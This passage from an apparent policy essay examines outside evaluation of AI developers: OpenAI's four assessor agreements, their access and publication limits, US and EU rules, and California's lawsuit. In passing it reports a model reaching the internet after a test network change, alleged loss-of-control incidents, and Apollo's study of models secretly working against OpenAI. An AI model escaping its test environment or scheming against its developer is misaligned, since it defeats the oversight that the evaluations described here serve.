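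METR isn't free of ties either. It takes no payment from AI companies, but it has said that free use of their models and access to unreleased ones give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff have close friends or relatives at AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has questioned its independence from Anthropic. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that people with enough expertise to do this work will probably have crossed paths. He is surely right, and it is a reason to ask evaluators to disclose these ties, since a field of a few dozen organisations could not avoid them.

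### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length. In the table, "checkpoint" means a saved copy of a model partway through training.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, records of interventions in training | Two reports |
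| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks, monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

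This is a real improvement on reviewing a finished model for a few days. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, which is about six times the effort that went into the DeepMind review if all six work full time. The records of interventions in training are also a kind of change record, because they should show when staff altered a run. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. A second, planned for early 2027, would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

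But the scope is narrow. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment is less expansive than METR proposed in October. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the chosen run. thezvi points out that none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, a main purpose of Amodei's proposal. A change to a test machine's network settings, like the one that let a model reach the internet in September, could fall outside all four agreements.

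OpenAI also controls much of the assessors' contact with its staff. Apollo may speak to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's Slack messages. Those messages could reveal unrecorded changes, as a plant's purchasing log can.

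The rules on publishing are more balanced than the rules on access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. That right is valuable, but it would do little when the concern is vague, as it was for the testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off. OpenAI could honestly decline to confirm a feeling, and readers wouldn't learn what it was about.

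METR accepts no payment for its assessments. thezvi thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks more like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which counts in its favour. But a firm whose main readers are OpenAI's researchers is closer to a supplier than to an outside reviewer.

The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called that promise "an awkward overpromise". Korbak has a dispute with OpenAI. Mother Jones, which made similar criticisms of the agreements, discloses that its parent organisation is suing the company. Their description of the terms is still accurate. Nathan Calvin, another critic, thinks the collaborations are reasonable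 if OpenAI treats them as a first step.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. These statements are compatible with access that falls well short of an employee's. Some limits are reasonable, since a company with recent security trouble has to be careful about who can copy its models. It is harder to see why security requires OpenAI to choose whom the assessors talk to.

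The quoted terms give none of the four a way to halt a training run or a release. Their main power is to publish, and the run they examined may be over by the time they do.

### What the law requires

Evaluators have to accept most of what AI companies offer them because the companies can turn them away. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that this would change only if laws required outside evaluations and set how extensive they must be. NPR added that no such laws exist. That is true of the main laws in California and New York, but it may be too strong overall because Illinois's SB 315 appears to provide for outside audits of large AI developers.

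California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they use outside assessors, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Neither law requires an independent audit. Two other Californian bills were introduced in 2025. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state.

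The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further, but signing it is voluntary. Its eighth commitment requires a signatory to make someone responsible for assessing how well the company manages severe risks and to report the results to its board. Gomez and colleagues suggest that internal auditors could do this assessment. The code also calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and not found one. The legal duties behind the code have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

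These rules mostly concern policies, incidents and models. SB 53 covers changes to the framework itself, but a developer can alter a training environment or a test network without sending anyone a change record. A regulator would usually learn of a bad change only after an incident.

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. It includes a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices. This promise is broader than a test of a finished model, but the accord is voluntary. ITPro reports that OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. thezvi finds that claim plausible, but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger promise.

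### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same week that it announced the agreements. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, his office alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. The office calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. Bonta also claims that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

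No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and says it has since strengthened its controls on AI agents and better isolated its test environments.

A state can demand records that an evaluator could only ask for. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September, but the office says the company hasn't answered its detailed questions. A court can also order a company to act differently, but the order usually comes long after the change that caused the harm. Much of this case concerns what OpenAI knew about its test environment before July. A dated record of who approved the network settings, and what they thought could go wrong, would be strong evidence for one side or the other.
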